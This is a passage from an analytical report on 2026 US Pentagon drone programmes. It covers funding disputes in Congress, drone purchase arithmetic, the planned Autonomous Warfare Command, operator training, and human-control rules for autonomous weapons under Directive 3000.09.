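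McConnell objects to the funding method, not to the drones. In a statement on 3 April, he said that regular appropriations were the right way to meet the military's needs. In the explanatory statement accompanying the bill he wrote, the committee says that progress on drones and munitions needs steady funding increases and that "one-time infusions of cash" won't achieve it alone. The senators argue that moving long-term purchases into one-time money weakens the demand signal that the Pentagon says it wants to send. The committee was harshest about a request for $43.4 billion in one-time money to begin multi-year missile contracts, which it called "at best, a contradiction in terms".

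Collins warned that the Pentagon was taking "a terrible risk", a phrase Novelly (2026) used as a headline. Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on McConnell's subcommittee, thought the whole request was far too large and doubted that Congress would ever enact the reconciliation part.

The committee also complains that the Pentagon spends reconciliation money slowly. Almost a year after Congress passed the 2025 reconciliation act, the Pentagon had committed only half of the act's funds. Flexible money is meant to spare officials from rushing, so this is weaker evidence than it seems, but it is at odds with the Pentagon's claim that the new money is urgent. The committee also notes that a continuing resolution does not extend programmes funded through reconciliation. That matters once the money runs out, but until then an office with several years of funding is better protected from a late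 budget than one that depends on yearly appropriations.

Both sides are partly right, because how long DAWG has to spend the money and whether Congress provides more later are separate questions. Whitney's argument supports giving DAWG more time, but that doesn't require a one-time payment. Congress could allow a longer period in a regular appropriations act, as it does for warships, whose funds can normally be spent over five years. Manufacturers would be better off if DAWG received a smaller sum every year and had several years to spend each one.

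Spread over five years, the $53.6 billion averages $10.7 billion a year, less than the $16.5 billion the Pentagon sought for drones and counter-drone weapons in fiscal 2026 alone. The two figures may not cover exactly the same systems, and the Pentagon meant to spend more in the early years. Still, if this money replaced the services' regular drone budgets, yearly spending could be lower by the end of the five years than it was before the "largest investment" in US history.

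### How many drones the money would buy

The table shows how many drones the Pentagon could buy with each of three sums if it spent the whole sum on one kind. For small drones, it uses two prices from the Drone Dominance Program, the last phase's target without munitions and the second phase's rounded average with munitions. For LUCAS, it uses the upper estimate for an armed drone.

| Sum | Small drones at $3,000 | Small drones at $6,000, with munitions | LUCAS at $55,000 |
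|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion (DAWG's regular request) | 333,000 | 167,000 | 18,000 |
| $3 billion (the Senate committee's addition) | 1 million | 500,000 | 55,000 |
| $16.9 billion (the full line for buying uncrewed systems) | 5.6 million | 2.8 million | 307,000 |

If the drones are small, the $1.1 billion already set aside for small drones would pay for a good part of Hegseth's first million, so he does not need $50 billion to reach that number. Over the next year or two, the shortage of compliant parts will probably limit small drones more than the budget will.

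A million large drones such as LUCAS would cost $55 billion, slightly more than the entire DAWG request, including the parts for logistics and defences. The committee's $3 billion would still buy about 40 times as many LUCAS drones as the 1,300 attack drones that Central Command had received by November, but DAWG also has to pay for software and other systems. If it spent half the money on LUCAS, it would get about 27,000 drones, which is still a very large force by American standards and equal to perhaps three months of Ukraine's production of long-range drones.

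### What the Pentagon would give up for drones

In June Michael said that if the reconciliation bill failed, the Pentagon would "make other trade-offs" and ask how many exquisite weapons it was willing to sacrifice for low-cost autonomous ones. Freedberg (2026), in *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*, reports that Michael compared this to balancing any other budget. This is the clearest statement by a senior official that drones should replace expensive weapons, at least in the budget.

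The Pentagon's request seems inconsistent with that priority. Officials put less than 2% of DAWG's money in the regular budget, which Congress was much more likely to pass than the reconciliation bill. They may have hoped that popular programmes such as drones and munitions would help that bill pass, but putting them there was a poor way to protect them.

Michael's trade-off also depends on Congress, which limits how much money the Pentagon can move between programmes on its own. The Senate committee has so far made a different choice, with a bill that provides an additional $47.2 billion for munitions, mostly for multi-year contracts for missiles such as the Tomahawk and the Patriot, compared with $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems together. The bill also includes $1.9 billion for newer munitions, including low-cost cruise missiles that could be used instead of LUCAS against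 the same targets. Rainey reports that some Pentagon officials are already working with congressional committees on a smaller budget. In those talks, Michael may have to name the weapons he would give up.

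## The Autonomous Warfare Command, training and doctrine

When the Pentagon divides up its budget, admirals argue for ships and Air Force generals argue for jets, but no four-star officer argues mainly for drones. Hegseth wants the commander of AutoWarCom to do that, and to have money, buying powers and a component in each service. Setting up the headquarters may be easier than getting units to fly, store and use up drones in the numbers Hegseth talks about, a scale no American force has tried.

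### What "service-like authorities" means

In the US military, the services recruit, train and equip troops, and the combatant commands direct them in operations. An ordinary combatant commander can ask for drones, but a service usually buys them. At Quantico, Hegseth listed AutoWarCom as one of six initiatives and said it would have "service-like authorities", which would let it do part of both jobs. Bot Mutiny's *Hegseth's Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Intercept, quotes him as promising the command "directed manpower, budget, acquisition authorities" and separate careers for its officers and enlisted troops.

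The closest precedent is Special Operations Command. Congress created it in 1987, over the Pentagon's objections, after a failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran had shown how badly the services' special units worked together. By law its commander has a separate budget and can develop and buy equipment that only special operations troops need. The services still pay for whatever those troops have in common with everyone else. The Army might supply a standard helicopter, for example, and Special Operations Command would pay for the changes its crews want.

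The Special Operations Command model fits drones only partly. That command buys for about 70,000 people, most of whom it also trains and commands, so its buyers hear quickly when something doesn't work. AutoWarCom would buy for riflemen, artillery crews and sailors who would still belong to their own services. Once every squad has an attack drone, the drone is common equipment, and under the special operations model the services would pay for it. Congress would have to divide spending between AutoWarCom and the services differently.

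Cyber Command is a better guide to how long it can take to set up a new command. It began in 2010 as a sub-unified command, a headquarters inside an existing combatant command. It became a full combatant command in 2018 and gained control of most of its budget only in 2024. Hegseth wants AutoWarCom to start work within a year.

Hegseth first planned a smaller command. On 29 April 2026 he told the House Armed Services Committee that the Pentagon would "shortly announce a sub-unified command of autonomous warfare", according to the law-firm blog Inside Government Contracts. A defence secretary can approve such a command without a new law, so it would have been quicker to set up, but its commander would have had to compete for money and attention inside the parent command. DefenseScoop described a middle option, a proposed "Robotic and Autonomous Systems Combatant Command" with special powers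 over testing but only limited powers to buy. Hegseth's September announcement went further than either plan and seems to have replaced the April one.

### What depends on Congress

The memorandum of 30 November sets these dates, Vincent reports:

- 4 December 2026: Project Agincourt sends guidance to the whole force and tells the services to set up career fields for robotics.
- 31 December 2026: its leaders consult Congress on AutoWarCom's buying powers and service-like authorities.
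- 7 January 2027: the Pentagon sends President Trump its choice of commander.
- 1 October 2027: AutoWarCom reaches "initial operational capability", meaning that it can do some of its job.

The president can probably establish the new combatant command without Congress, although Vincent writes that it requires congressional authorisation. Existing law lets presidents establish combatant commands, and Trump used it in 2018 to order the creation of Space Command. But he would need Congress to give the new command a permanent budget and buying authority like that of Special Operations Command. The Senate also has to confirm a four-star commander, and Democrats will control it by the time the nomination is due.

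Congress normally grants such powers in the yearly defence authorization act, which it usually finishes in December. If the talks run until 31 December, they would end too late for the fiscal 2027 act unless Congress delays it into the new year. The next act would normally become law in December 2027, about two months after AutoWarCom's start date.

According to the memorandum, if Congress does not act, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". AutoWarCom could then open on time with delegated powers, but a later secretary could withdraw them. Replicator, which never had a permanent home, similarly lost its backing when Kathleen Hicks left office.

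### Project Agincourt and "warfighting acquisition"

Owen West, a Marine veteran and former Goldman Sachs energy trader, leads Project Agincourt as chief executive. He took a leave of absence from DIU to do so, and his deputy, Travis Metz, became DIU's acting director, according to *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes ‘leave of absence’* (Vincent, 2026). The chief operating officer is Max Strasiser, a senior chief petty officer in the Navy SEALs who had led the development of uncrewed boats and aircraft for one of their units. Hegseth gave West responsibility for "strategic risk, resources, and scale" and Strasiser responsibility for solving operational problems, Vincent reports. An enlisted sailor rarely gets a job like this in the Pentagon, and the appointment puts someone who has worked on the equipment close to the decisions about buying it.

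The two men are also trying out what Hegseth calls "warfighting acquisition". In the usual process, a unit that needs a new radio for its drones tells its service, which writes a requirement, puts money in a budget that Congress may pass two years later, and gives the work to a buying office. In Ukraine, the enemy would have changed its jammers many times by then. Hegseth wants operators and engineers to work on the problem together, and units closer to the front to control more of the money. He wrote in a memorandum of 30 September that the system's output should be "not a particular drone, but the ability to adapt in combat", a line quoted in Vincent's *Bonnie Evangelista to lead drone buying on Pentagon's new DRPM-UxS team* (2026).

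In an open letter to troops and industry, West and Strasiser proposed judging success by how fast an operational problem gets a fielded solution that industry can produce at scale, according to *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). This is a better measure than the number of drones bought, because it would reveal when a large stock of drones no longer works against current jammers, but it does not justify buying millions of drones.

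Giving units money for drones is harder than sending them engineers. An American brigade commander cannot simply pay a drone maker, because Congress appropriates money for particular purposes and only authorised contracting officers can sign contracts. One practical solution is a catalogue of approved drones from which units order directly, much as Ukrainian units choose equipment with their ePoints. The Pentagon seems to be moving towards such a system. Hegseth's June memorandum put every Pentagon "marketplace" for uncrewed systems under one manager. Bonnie Evangelista, who now leads procurement for that manager's office, previously helped found a Pentagon marketplace for AI and data products.

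Manufacturers are interested in Project Agincourt, which plans an industry day in Reston, Virginia, on 15 December. Registration is already full, with a limit of two people per company, according to the event page, DRPM-UxS's *Project Agincourt* (2026).

Two former defence officials told The Intercept that the arrangement would probably lead to contracting fraud and technological failures, and one former official predicted "a fiasco financially", Bot Mutiny reports. Gabe Murphy, an analyst at the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, objected to Hegseth's suggestion that the military test weapons on battlefields whenever feasible. He said the command's purpose was to "cut out the oversight that autonomous systems so desperately need".

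Murphy is right about safety but less persuasive about performance. Testers can find out at home whether a warhead might explode in a soldier's hands, and the Drone Dominance Program still requires a safety review for each new live munition. A test range can only partly show whether a drone will get past a Russian or Iranian jammer. The Pentagon could have learned a lot about that from using LUCAS against Iran, but without published hit rates, outsiders cannot judge whether testing in combat worked.

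Project Meridian gives the fear of conflicts of interest a more specific basis. Hegseth also announced this 120-day study of future warfare, which is led by Elon Musk, the Anduril founder Palmer Luckey and the former House speaker Newt Gingrich. Musk's and Luckey's companies sell to the Pentagon, and Luckey's makes drones. The study's board includes Francis "Bing" West, a former assistant defence secretary and Owen West's father. Meridian makes no purchases itself, but its findings could influence what AutoWarCom is asked to buy.

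### Which office does what

AutoWarCom will join many existing offices in its field. The most powerful is that of the portfolio manager for unmanned systems, a post that Hegseth created in June 2026 and gave to West and Strasiser on 30 September.

| Office | Main job | Answers to |
|---|---|---|
| Project Agincourt | Prepares AutoWarCom | Hegseth |
| Portfolio manager for unmanned systems | Directs drone budgets, buying, testing and standards | Hegseth |
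| DIU | Deals with commercial companies and runs the Drone Dominance Program | Hegseth |
| Joint Task Force-Autonomous Warfare (formerly DAWG) | Works on larger attack drones | Portfolio manager |
| Task Force Easy | Improves small attack drones and ground robots, and develops tactics | Portfolio manager, apparently |
| Joint Interagency Task Force 401 | Buys defences against drones | Portfolio manager |
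| The services | Sign contracts, and train and equip units | Hegseth |

The portfolio manager's authority covers drones in Groups 1 to 3, which include both the small FPVs and LUCAS. In the June memorandum, the Department of War placed the directors of DAWG and the counter-drone task force under the manager but left their staff where they were. The staff can therefore belong to one organisation and take direction from another. This probably explains why one account puts DAWG's successor inside Special Operations Command while Colonel Michael Penn, who commands Task Force Easy, says it reports directly to the portfolio manager (Vincent, *U.S. military debuts new Task Force Easy*, 2026).

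On paper, the manager can order changes to the drone budgets that the services submit, with the deputy secretary settling disputes, and can tell the services' contracting offices to handle drones first. He can also nominate a programme for a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill its orders ahead of others. The rating would give drone makers priority for scarce motors and chips but would not increase the supply.

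The manager has no authority over existing major weapons programmes, so he cannot take money from a missile or a fighter to pay for drones. Hegseth, his deputy and Congress would have to decide whether cheap drones replace expensive weapons. Under the memorandum, the manager also has no say in how forces use drones in operations. AutoWarCom could add that power because it would be a combatant command.

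DIU is the least tightly connected part of the arrangement. The memorandum makes it the main contact with industry for the manager's programmes, but its head, Metz, reports to Hegseth rather than West. DIU has narrowed its work from seven areas to three, two of which are drones and autonomous warfare. The overlap may cause little trouble while West and Metz, his former deputy, run the two offices, but it would matter more if either man left.

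### The arithmetic of a million drones a year

A million drones a year is 4,000 on each of 250 working days. American companies delivered about that many in a month over the summer of 2026. At the second round's average price, a million drones a year would cost about $4 billion before munitions, roughly equal to DAWG's entire budget if Congress adopts the Senate committee's figure.

The number of drones in storage equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by their average wait. If a drone spends six months between the factory and its last flight, the military will have 500,000 in storage at any time. If 45% of them come with live warheads, the minimum in the second round, it will also be storing 225,000 warheads. Cutting the wait to three months would halve both numbers. A unit can keep unarmed drones in a supply room, but warheads need magazines at a safe distance from other buildings.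 Lithium batteries can catch fire and keep best when partly charged, so a unit also needs a safe place to store them, and chargers and generators to prepare them for flight.

To keep the stock from growing every year, troops also have to use up a million drones a year, nearly all of them in training. If they did so at 50 bases, each base would lose 80 drones every working day. If each drone made five 15-minute flights before it broke, the base would have to fit in 100 hours of flying a day. It would need to keep 12 or 13 drones in the air throughout an eight-hour day, on radio channels that do not interfere with one another and in airspace that helicopters also need.

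The number of pilots needed depends on how many drones each one uses up. The next table assumes a five-week course for every new operator, as in Ukraine, one instructor for every six students, and 45 teaching weeks a year.

| Drones each operator uses up in a year | Operators needed | Instructors needed to train them all in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | about 1,850 |
| 20 | 50,000 | about 930 |
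| 50 | 20,000 | about 370 |

These are illustrations, and the military could spread the first courses over several years. But they show why planning for millions of drones largely means planning for training. A soldier who loses only ten drones a year probably gets little practice with a weapon that takes months to master, but giving each operator 50 means far fewer people get drones.

### New jobs for drone operators

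The Army has started to train tactical uncrewed aircraft specialists, a new job known as 15X. In a 15-week course at Fort Huachuca in Arizona, soldiers learn to assemble, repair and fly drones of several sizes. Nieberg (2026), in *The Army's new drone-first soldiers are already graduating from training school*, reported 250 graduates by the end of August and an expected 770 by the end of the year. That increase fits a class of about 30 graduating every week, or roughly 1,500 soldiers a year.

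At that rate the school would need more than 30 years to train 50,000 operators. It was not designed to train that many, since its course emphasises large, long-distance drones. All new soldiers now get a short introduction to drones in basic training, but most FPV pilots will have to learn in their own units, and the Army has not yet found many instructors to teach them.

The variety of drones makes teaching harder. Colonel Michael Gourgues, whose brigade runs the training, compared his job to teaching a soldier to shoot 30 weapons instead of one rifle. His instructors change the course for every class and try to produce a "jack of all trades" who can adapt to an unfamiliar drone. The Drone Dominance Program adds to the variety every six months by choosing new winners.

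Army Special Forces found that commanders from brigade level upwards did not know how to fit robots into their operations. On 2 October 2026 ten warrant officers, who are technical experts ranking between enlisted soldiers and most other officers, finished the first course meant to fix this. They spent 19 weeks writing code, working with AI and connecting drones, ground robots and jammers in shared networks, according to *Army Special Forces graduate first batch of Robotics Technician Integrators* (Lawrence, 2026). They will now advise commanders, though ten people cannot advise many brigades. General Christopher LaNeve, the acting Army chief of staff, wants to extend the scheme to the whole Army.

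The Marine Corps set up an Attack Drone Team at Quantico in early 2025 to fly FPV drones in competitions and pass on what it learned. The Marines said at the time that such drones let a squad hit targets up to 20 kilometres away for less than $5,000. A year later, most drones in the first Gauntlet could not fly half that far, so the claim described the best drones under good conditions.

Task Force Easy is trying to turn this scattered experience into common practice. It has a team that writes tactics and training standards and helps the Army's combat training centres evaluate new equipment. "We're slower, less effective," Penn told the October conference, adding that the answer was "adaptation dominance", not just buying drones. Whole brigades fight a mock enemy at the training centres, which may be the Army's best substitute for Ukraine's feedback from combat if the mock enemy has good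 jammers and is allowed to use them.

### From scarce weapon to ammunition

American forces traditionally treated drones as aircraft. A headquarters owned a few, decided which unit could use them, and expected them back. A soldier who lost one could face a formal inquiry into who should pay. In July 2025, Hegseth gave unit commanders more authority over small drones and reclassified them as consumables, like grenades or batteries. A sergeant could then send a drone to attack an enemy machine gun without asking a colonel, and would write the drone off as spent ammunition.

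Speed matters as much as permission. Jakub Jajcay's team in Ukraine needed about fifteen minutes for an FPV strike, and a request to brigade could easily take so long that the target moves. Soldiers also train differently when drones are treated as ammunition rather than property. A pilot who knows that a crash will bring paperwork avoids the difficult flights that are worth practising.

Drones treated as ammunition can still run short. When shells run short, an army headquarters limits how many each unit may fire per day, and it would do the same with drones. Ukrainian brigades need about 2,500 FPVs a month by one estimate. At that rate, the 54,000 or so drones that the Pentagon could have received by the end of 2026, if deliveries go well, would supply ten American brigades for about two months, even if troops had used none in training. Commanders would have to ration a stock that small,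 so a doctrine that lets small units use drones freely depends on factories delivering something close to the numbers Hegseth has promised.

Higher headquarters must still make some decisions even if small units have unlimited drones. Jajcay's team lost some of its drones to friendly jammers and to interference from other drones. A company that launches whenever it likes may also endanger friendly helicopters. Higher headquarters can handle both problems by allotting frequencies and blocks of airspace in advance and letting small units attack freely within them.

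The Army has not decided how to organize its drone pilots. Nieberg reports that 15X soldiers might join infantry units or form separate drone teams behind the front, much like artillery. Pilots in infantry units can respond faster because they are with the soldiers who need the strike. Separate teams protect pilots, whom Russia targets in Ukraine, and let experienced ones practise together. An army could use both, with squads flying simple drones and specialists flying long-range ones.

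Hegseth has also set targets for units, but meeting them would show little about any of this. He ordered the Army to put uncrewed systems in every division by the end of 2026, according to the U.S. Army's *Hegseth tasks Army to transform to leaner, more lethal force*. A division has well over 10,000 soldiers, so a few dozen drones would meet the order without changing how most of its soldiers fight. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software, more than the drones themselves, will decide the next war, and that the military has to absorb it through doctrine, tactics and training. Counting the divisions that have drones would not show whether the military has done so.

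### Does a separate command help?

Supporters of a separate command think the services will not move fast enough alone. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) presents AutoWarCom as an answer to a buying system that lags behind technology. In 2025, before Hegseth adopted the idea, the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, called for a Digital Command and a Digital Warfare Corps to exploit sensors, AI and autonomy (Waterman, 2025, *Pentagon Needs a Digital Command*). Miller (2026), a defence technology investor, wrote that a unified command could become "the backbone of American security" if it brings fighters and engineers together.

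Both have something to gain, and Schmidt also founded Perennial Autonomy, one of the Pentagon's drone suppliers. Their case still has some historical support. Special operations troops had trouble getting money and promotions from services that cared more about tanks, ships and jets, but funding and promotions improved after Congress gave them a headquarters. Drone specialists could face the same trouble, and talented young officers will avoid the field if nobody in it ever becomes a general.

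The services' record since 2025 is mixed. The Army created the 15X job, opened its motor line and ordered its own autonomy command without waiting for AutoWarCom, and Special Forces began planning their robotics course in 2022. But one former official says the services' purchases for Replicator fell. The services seem willing to train people for drones but less willing to give up other equipment to pay for the drones. This supports giving a command its own money more than it supports giving it its own troops.

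The main objection is that a separate command could pull drones away from the forces that need them. The Ukrainian units that Jack Watling admires combine drones with armour, artillery and infantry, which takes troops months of training together. If AutoWarCom owned the pilots, a battalion would have to request a drone team from another organisation, as it did when drones were treated as scarce aircraft rather than as ammunition. Ukraine, sometimes cited as a model for a separate force, created a branch for uncrewed systems in 2024, but its ordinary brigades kept their own drone units.

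The plan also risks creating too many headquarters. Each service will have a component of AutoWarCom, the Army will have its own autonomy command, and the portfolio manager and DIU will still be making purchases. Each will want approval authority, and if that lengthens the chain above frontline units, Hegseth's promise to move decisions closer to those units will be hard to keep.

It would be sensible to centralise what units cannot do well alone and leave the flying to them. One office can set common standards for radios and batteries, buy warheads in bulk, reserve training ranges, negotiate for frequencies and move a good design quickly from one service to another. Infantry, artillery and ships' crews should keep their own pilots, with a small central force for long-range strikes. Hegseth's plan for a component in each service could produce something close to this arrangement, or it could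 produce four drone forces, each cut off from the rest of its service.

The instructions on career fields that were due on 4 December will be an early sign of whether drones stay with the troops who use them. They probably will if an infantry sergeant can become an expert drone pilot and still win promotion in the infantry. If pilots have to move to AutoWarCom to advance, the best ones will go there, and battalions will have to request them from the command.

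## Human control over drones in very large numbers

The Army trains pilots who each fly one small drone at a time, but its leaders don't expect that to last. In October 2025 General James Mingus, then the Army's vice chief of staff, said that one operator would soon direct "dozens — if not hundreds" of drones, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Army Secretary*. Software would then have to do most of the pilot's work, possibly including choosing what to attack. Pentagon policy permits software to make that choice under certain conditions, although officials have assured Congress and reporters that a person always stays in control.

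### What AI does in a drone

Many drones navigate by satellite signals, which an enemy can jam or fake. A drone with a camera and enough computing power can instead compare the ground below with stored images, or use shifts in the picture to work out how far it has moved. Both methods work badly over open water or in fog, because the camera picks up few distinct features.

Software can also keep a drone on target in the last moments of an attack, when the video often breaks up. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and the drone follows that part of the image and steers towards it. A person has still chosen the target, but can't correct a mistake once the link has failed. Software that recognises tanks could also find a tank that nobody had marked.

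One person can direct several aircraft only if another program coordinates them. The operator sets a task, such as searching a valley, and the program divides up the area, plans the routes and keeps the drones apart. CSIS calls this "orchestration" and considers it the most neglected part of autonomous warfare. Ukraine flies about 400 types of drone and keeps track of them with a shared battlefield program called Delta, which began in 2016 as a digital map drawn by volunteers.

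Pilots still steer most of the small drones that the Pentagon is buying. Travis Metz told the Senate Armed Services Committee in March 2026 that the second round of the Drone Dominance Program would require companies to "start to build out" software that copes with jamming and reduces the pilot's workload. It is unclear how much of that software the round's 60,000 drones will carry. Owen West said at the same hearing that he wanted to "plow in autonomy" by the second or third competition, so that the military would have drones with that capability in 2027.

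LUCAS already flies to stored coordinates without a pilot, which takes an autopilot but no AI. The Hivemind software that would let several LUCAS drones coordinate and change their routes is still a plan. Drones that find and attack targets entirely by themselves are further off. CSIS writes that no country has fielded one and that Russia has come closest with its V2U drone, but later in the same paper it says Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". The first statement is more specific and probably safer to rely on.

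### Why large numbers favour autonomy

According to CSIS, a single FPV strike in Ukraine takes three to six people. Each drone needs a pilot. The team also includes someone who watches sensors and jamming, an engineer who prepares the warhead, and a commander who approves the attack.

An army can use a large number of drones in a year and still have a human pilot for each, because one pilot can fly many drones in succession. Ukraine used more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, mostly in this way. Human control becomes difficult when an army wants many drones in the air at once. A thousand FPVs arriving together would need a thousand pilots and, if the teams shared no staff, 3,000 to 6,000 people in total, about as many as a brigade. Saturating an enemy's defences depends on such mass arrivals. The millions of drones that Hegseth foresees would therefore need autonomy for attacks by large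 groups, but not if troops use them a few at a time.

Jamming is a separate reason for autonomy, even for a single drone. If jamming cuts off the pilot's contact with the drone, onboard software might still finish the attack.

An operator who divides a 15-minute flight equally among N drones can watch each one for 900/N seconds. If all the drones reach their targets within the same two minutes, and the operator needs 30 seconds to look at a target and decide whether the attack should go ahead, there is time for only four decisions, however many drones there are.

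| Drones per operator | Average attention per drone | Share of attacks the operator can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 minutes | 100% |
| 4 | 3 minutes 45 seconds | 100% |
| 10 | 90 seconds | 40% |
| 50 | 18 seconds | 8% |
| 100 | 9 seconds | 4% |
| 300 | 3 seconds | about 1% |

If the software picks the wrong target 2% of the time, a raid by 100 drones will include two wrong attacks on average. An operator who checks four of the 100 attacks at random and spots every error among them would stop a wrong attack in only about one raid in 13.

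An army can improve on this in several ways, but all have drawbacks. The software could flag doubtful targets for the operator, which helps only if its uncertainty estimates are accurate. The army could spread the drones' arrival over 50 minutes, giving the operator 30 seconds for each of the hundred but also giving the defenders time to reload. Or a person could approve the targets before launch. That works well for a fuel depot, which will still be there when the drones arrive, but a truck may have driven into a village by then.

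### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is DoD Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Ashton Carter, then the deputy defence secretary, issued it in November 2012, and Kathleen Hicks approved a new version in January 2023, seven months before she announced Replicator. The 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. A weapon counts as autonomous even if an operator can watch it and call off the attack.

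A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. The operator can select a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks, and let the weapon home in on it. "Any tank of this model" is too broad to count as a specific group.

Both kinds of weapon must leave the people who command and operate them "appropriate levels of human judgment" over when to use force. The directive doesn't define "appropriate". It also doesn't prohibit any particular weapon, as Michael Horowitz, the official who oversaw the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense (2023). The 2023 version doesn't require a human "in the loop", meaning someone who approves each attack, although people often assume it does. The original version didn't either, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out.

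The directive's practical requirements are more definite. The military must test hardware and software in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and lawyers must review each weapon. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator for further instructions. Operators need training, a display they can understand and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

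Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before troops receive them. The under secretary for policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the development decision, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the fielding decision. Emil Michael, a leading advocate of autonomous weapons, holds the research and engineering post. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the directive's separate testing rules still apply.

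Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the Pentagon was serious about having a policy but called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal problems. Outsiders have little basis for judging how strict the senior review is. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon was still saying little about its reviews nine months after the revision.

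### Which drones need senior review

The directive's wording suggests the following categories, though the Pentagon may classify a particular model differently.

| Drone and method of attack | Likely category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| FPV that a pilot steers until impact | Outside the directive, as a manually guided munition | No |
| FPV that holds a target the pilot chose | Semi-autonomous | No |
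| LUCAS flying to coordinates that a person chose | Semi-autonomous | No |
| LUCAS homing on a particular group of ships that an operator chose | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Any drone that searches an area and attacks whatever vehicles its software recognises | Autonomous | Yes, twice |

The directive lists wire-guided munitions among the weapons it excludes, and an FPV on a fibre-optic cable closely resembles one. If officials instead treated a piloted FPV as a remotely operated aircraft, the directive would apply, but the drone would still not need senior review. The Pentagon therefore needs neither senior review nor a waiver to buy most of the drones it now has on order.

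A software update could turn a drone into an autonomous weapon by letting it choose its own targets, without any visible change to the aircraft. The drone would then need senior review. An approved autonomous weapon needs a new review if its algorithms change so much that the old approval no longer covers them. The military must also check that smaller changes have not weakened critical safety features. These rules are hard to follow when companies often retrain their models every night, as Metz described.

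CSIS describes a harder case, in which one program assigns targets to hundreds of drones. Each drone looks semi-autonomous because it attacks only the target it receives, but the program, rather than a person, may have chosen that target. CSIS wants the directive to treat such a program as a weapon in its own right. The existing definition arguably covers it, because its test is whether an operator selected the target. But the directive exempts systems that are not weapons, and an office under time pressure could describe its program as planning software. CSIS is right that the revised text should close that gap.

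### The revision that Trump ordered

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered Hegseth to update the directive by 3 September and then review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells the security agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. It also requires them to be able to monitor and correct AI systems. Both aims are reasonable, but they conflict when a slow test that might find a fault delays deployment.

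A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth that a hasty revision could lead to attacks on American or allied troops and on civilians. Gallego (2026) also warned that an enemy might trick a poorly tested weapon into hitting the wrong people so that the country hosting American forces withdraws their bases or flight rights. He asked whether DAWG had any staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. About a week after sending the letter, he had received no answer, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

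Others were less worried about the order. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that any policy on this technology will be out of date within six months, which is an argument for the yearly reviews. Horowitz said he was not very concerned because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for tighter definitions within the existing framework because people routinely confuse semi-autonomous weapons with those an operator only supervises.

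Horowitz would prefer Congress to write the human role into law, and the Senate Armed Services Committee has tried. Its draft of the 2027 defence policy act would put the directive's review process and its standard of human judgment into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would require:

- supervision by human operators, with a way to intervene or end an attack
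- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
- records of the data and logic behind each choice of target
- a central register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses

Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep people in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The draft also endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so its supporters include both people who want more such weapons and people who want tighter control.

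The requirement for manual control will be hard to apply to a drone built to keep flying when jamming cuts its link. Congress would have to say whether such a drone meets the requirement if it breaks off the attack by itself. The draft also relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to ensure that the weapons work against an enemy that adapts, but the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

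Much of the committee's language comes from a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. When Senate Democrats blocked the defence policy act in July, they also held up the rules Reed had helped write. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include such protections in the act.

### What "on the loop" means

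Reed had warned at the March hearing that with many autonomous systems in operation there is "an increased chance for miscalculation". To prevent it, he said, the military has to fit the drones into its system of command as well as buy equipment. Metz, who had 28 seconds to reply, said that operators are "on the loop on this 100 percent of the time" and that Pentagon lawyers were involved at every step to keep "full control of these systems".

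A person on the loop supervises a weapon and can stop it but does not approve each step. Metz's assurance is easy to believe for an FPV with a working link, because its pilot does more than supervise. It can't be literally true of a drone whose link an enemy has jammed, and Metz had just told Reed that the second round would encourage software for that situation. The operator could have chosen the target before losing contact, which may be enough under the directive, but could no longer call off the attack if a civilian walked into view.

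In June a Pentagon official gave NOTUS a stronger assurance, saying that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and attributing this principle to Directive 3000.09. The directive contains no such rule. The official may have been describing current practice accurately, but the Pentagon could change that practice without changing its policy.

Mingus's description of the future fits neither assurance. He spoke of troops launching automated drones with the instruction "go out, report back when you have accomplished your mission", so an operator would hear from a drone only after it had attacked and would not be supervising it.

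### More precise strikes, or supervision in name only

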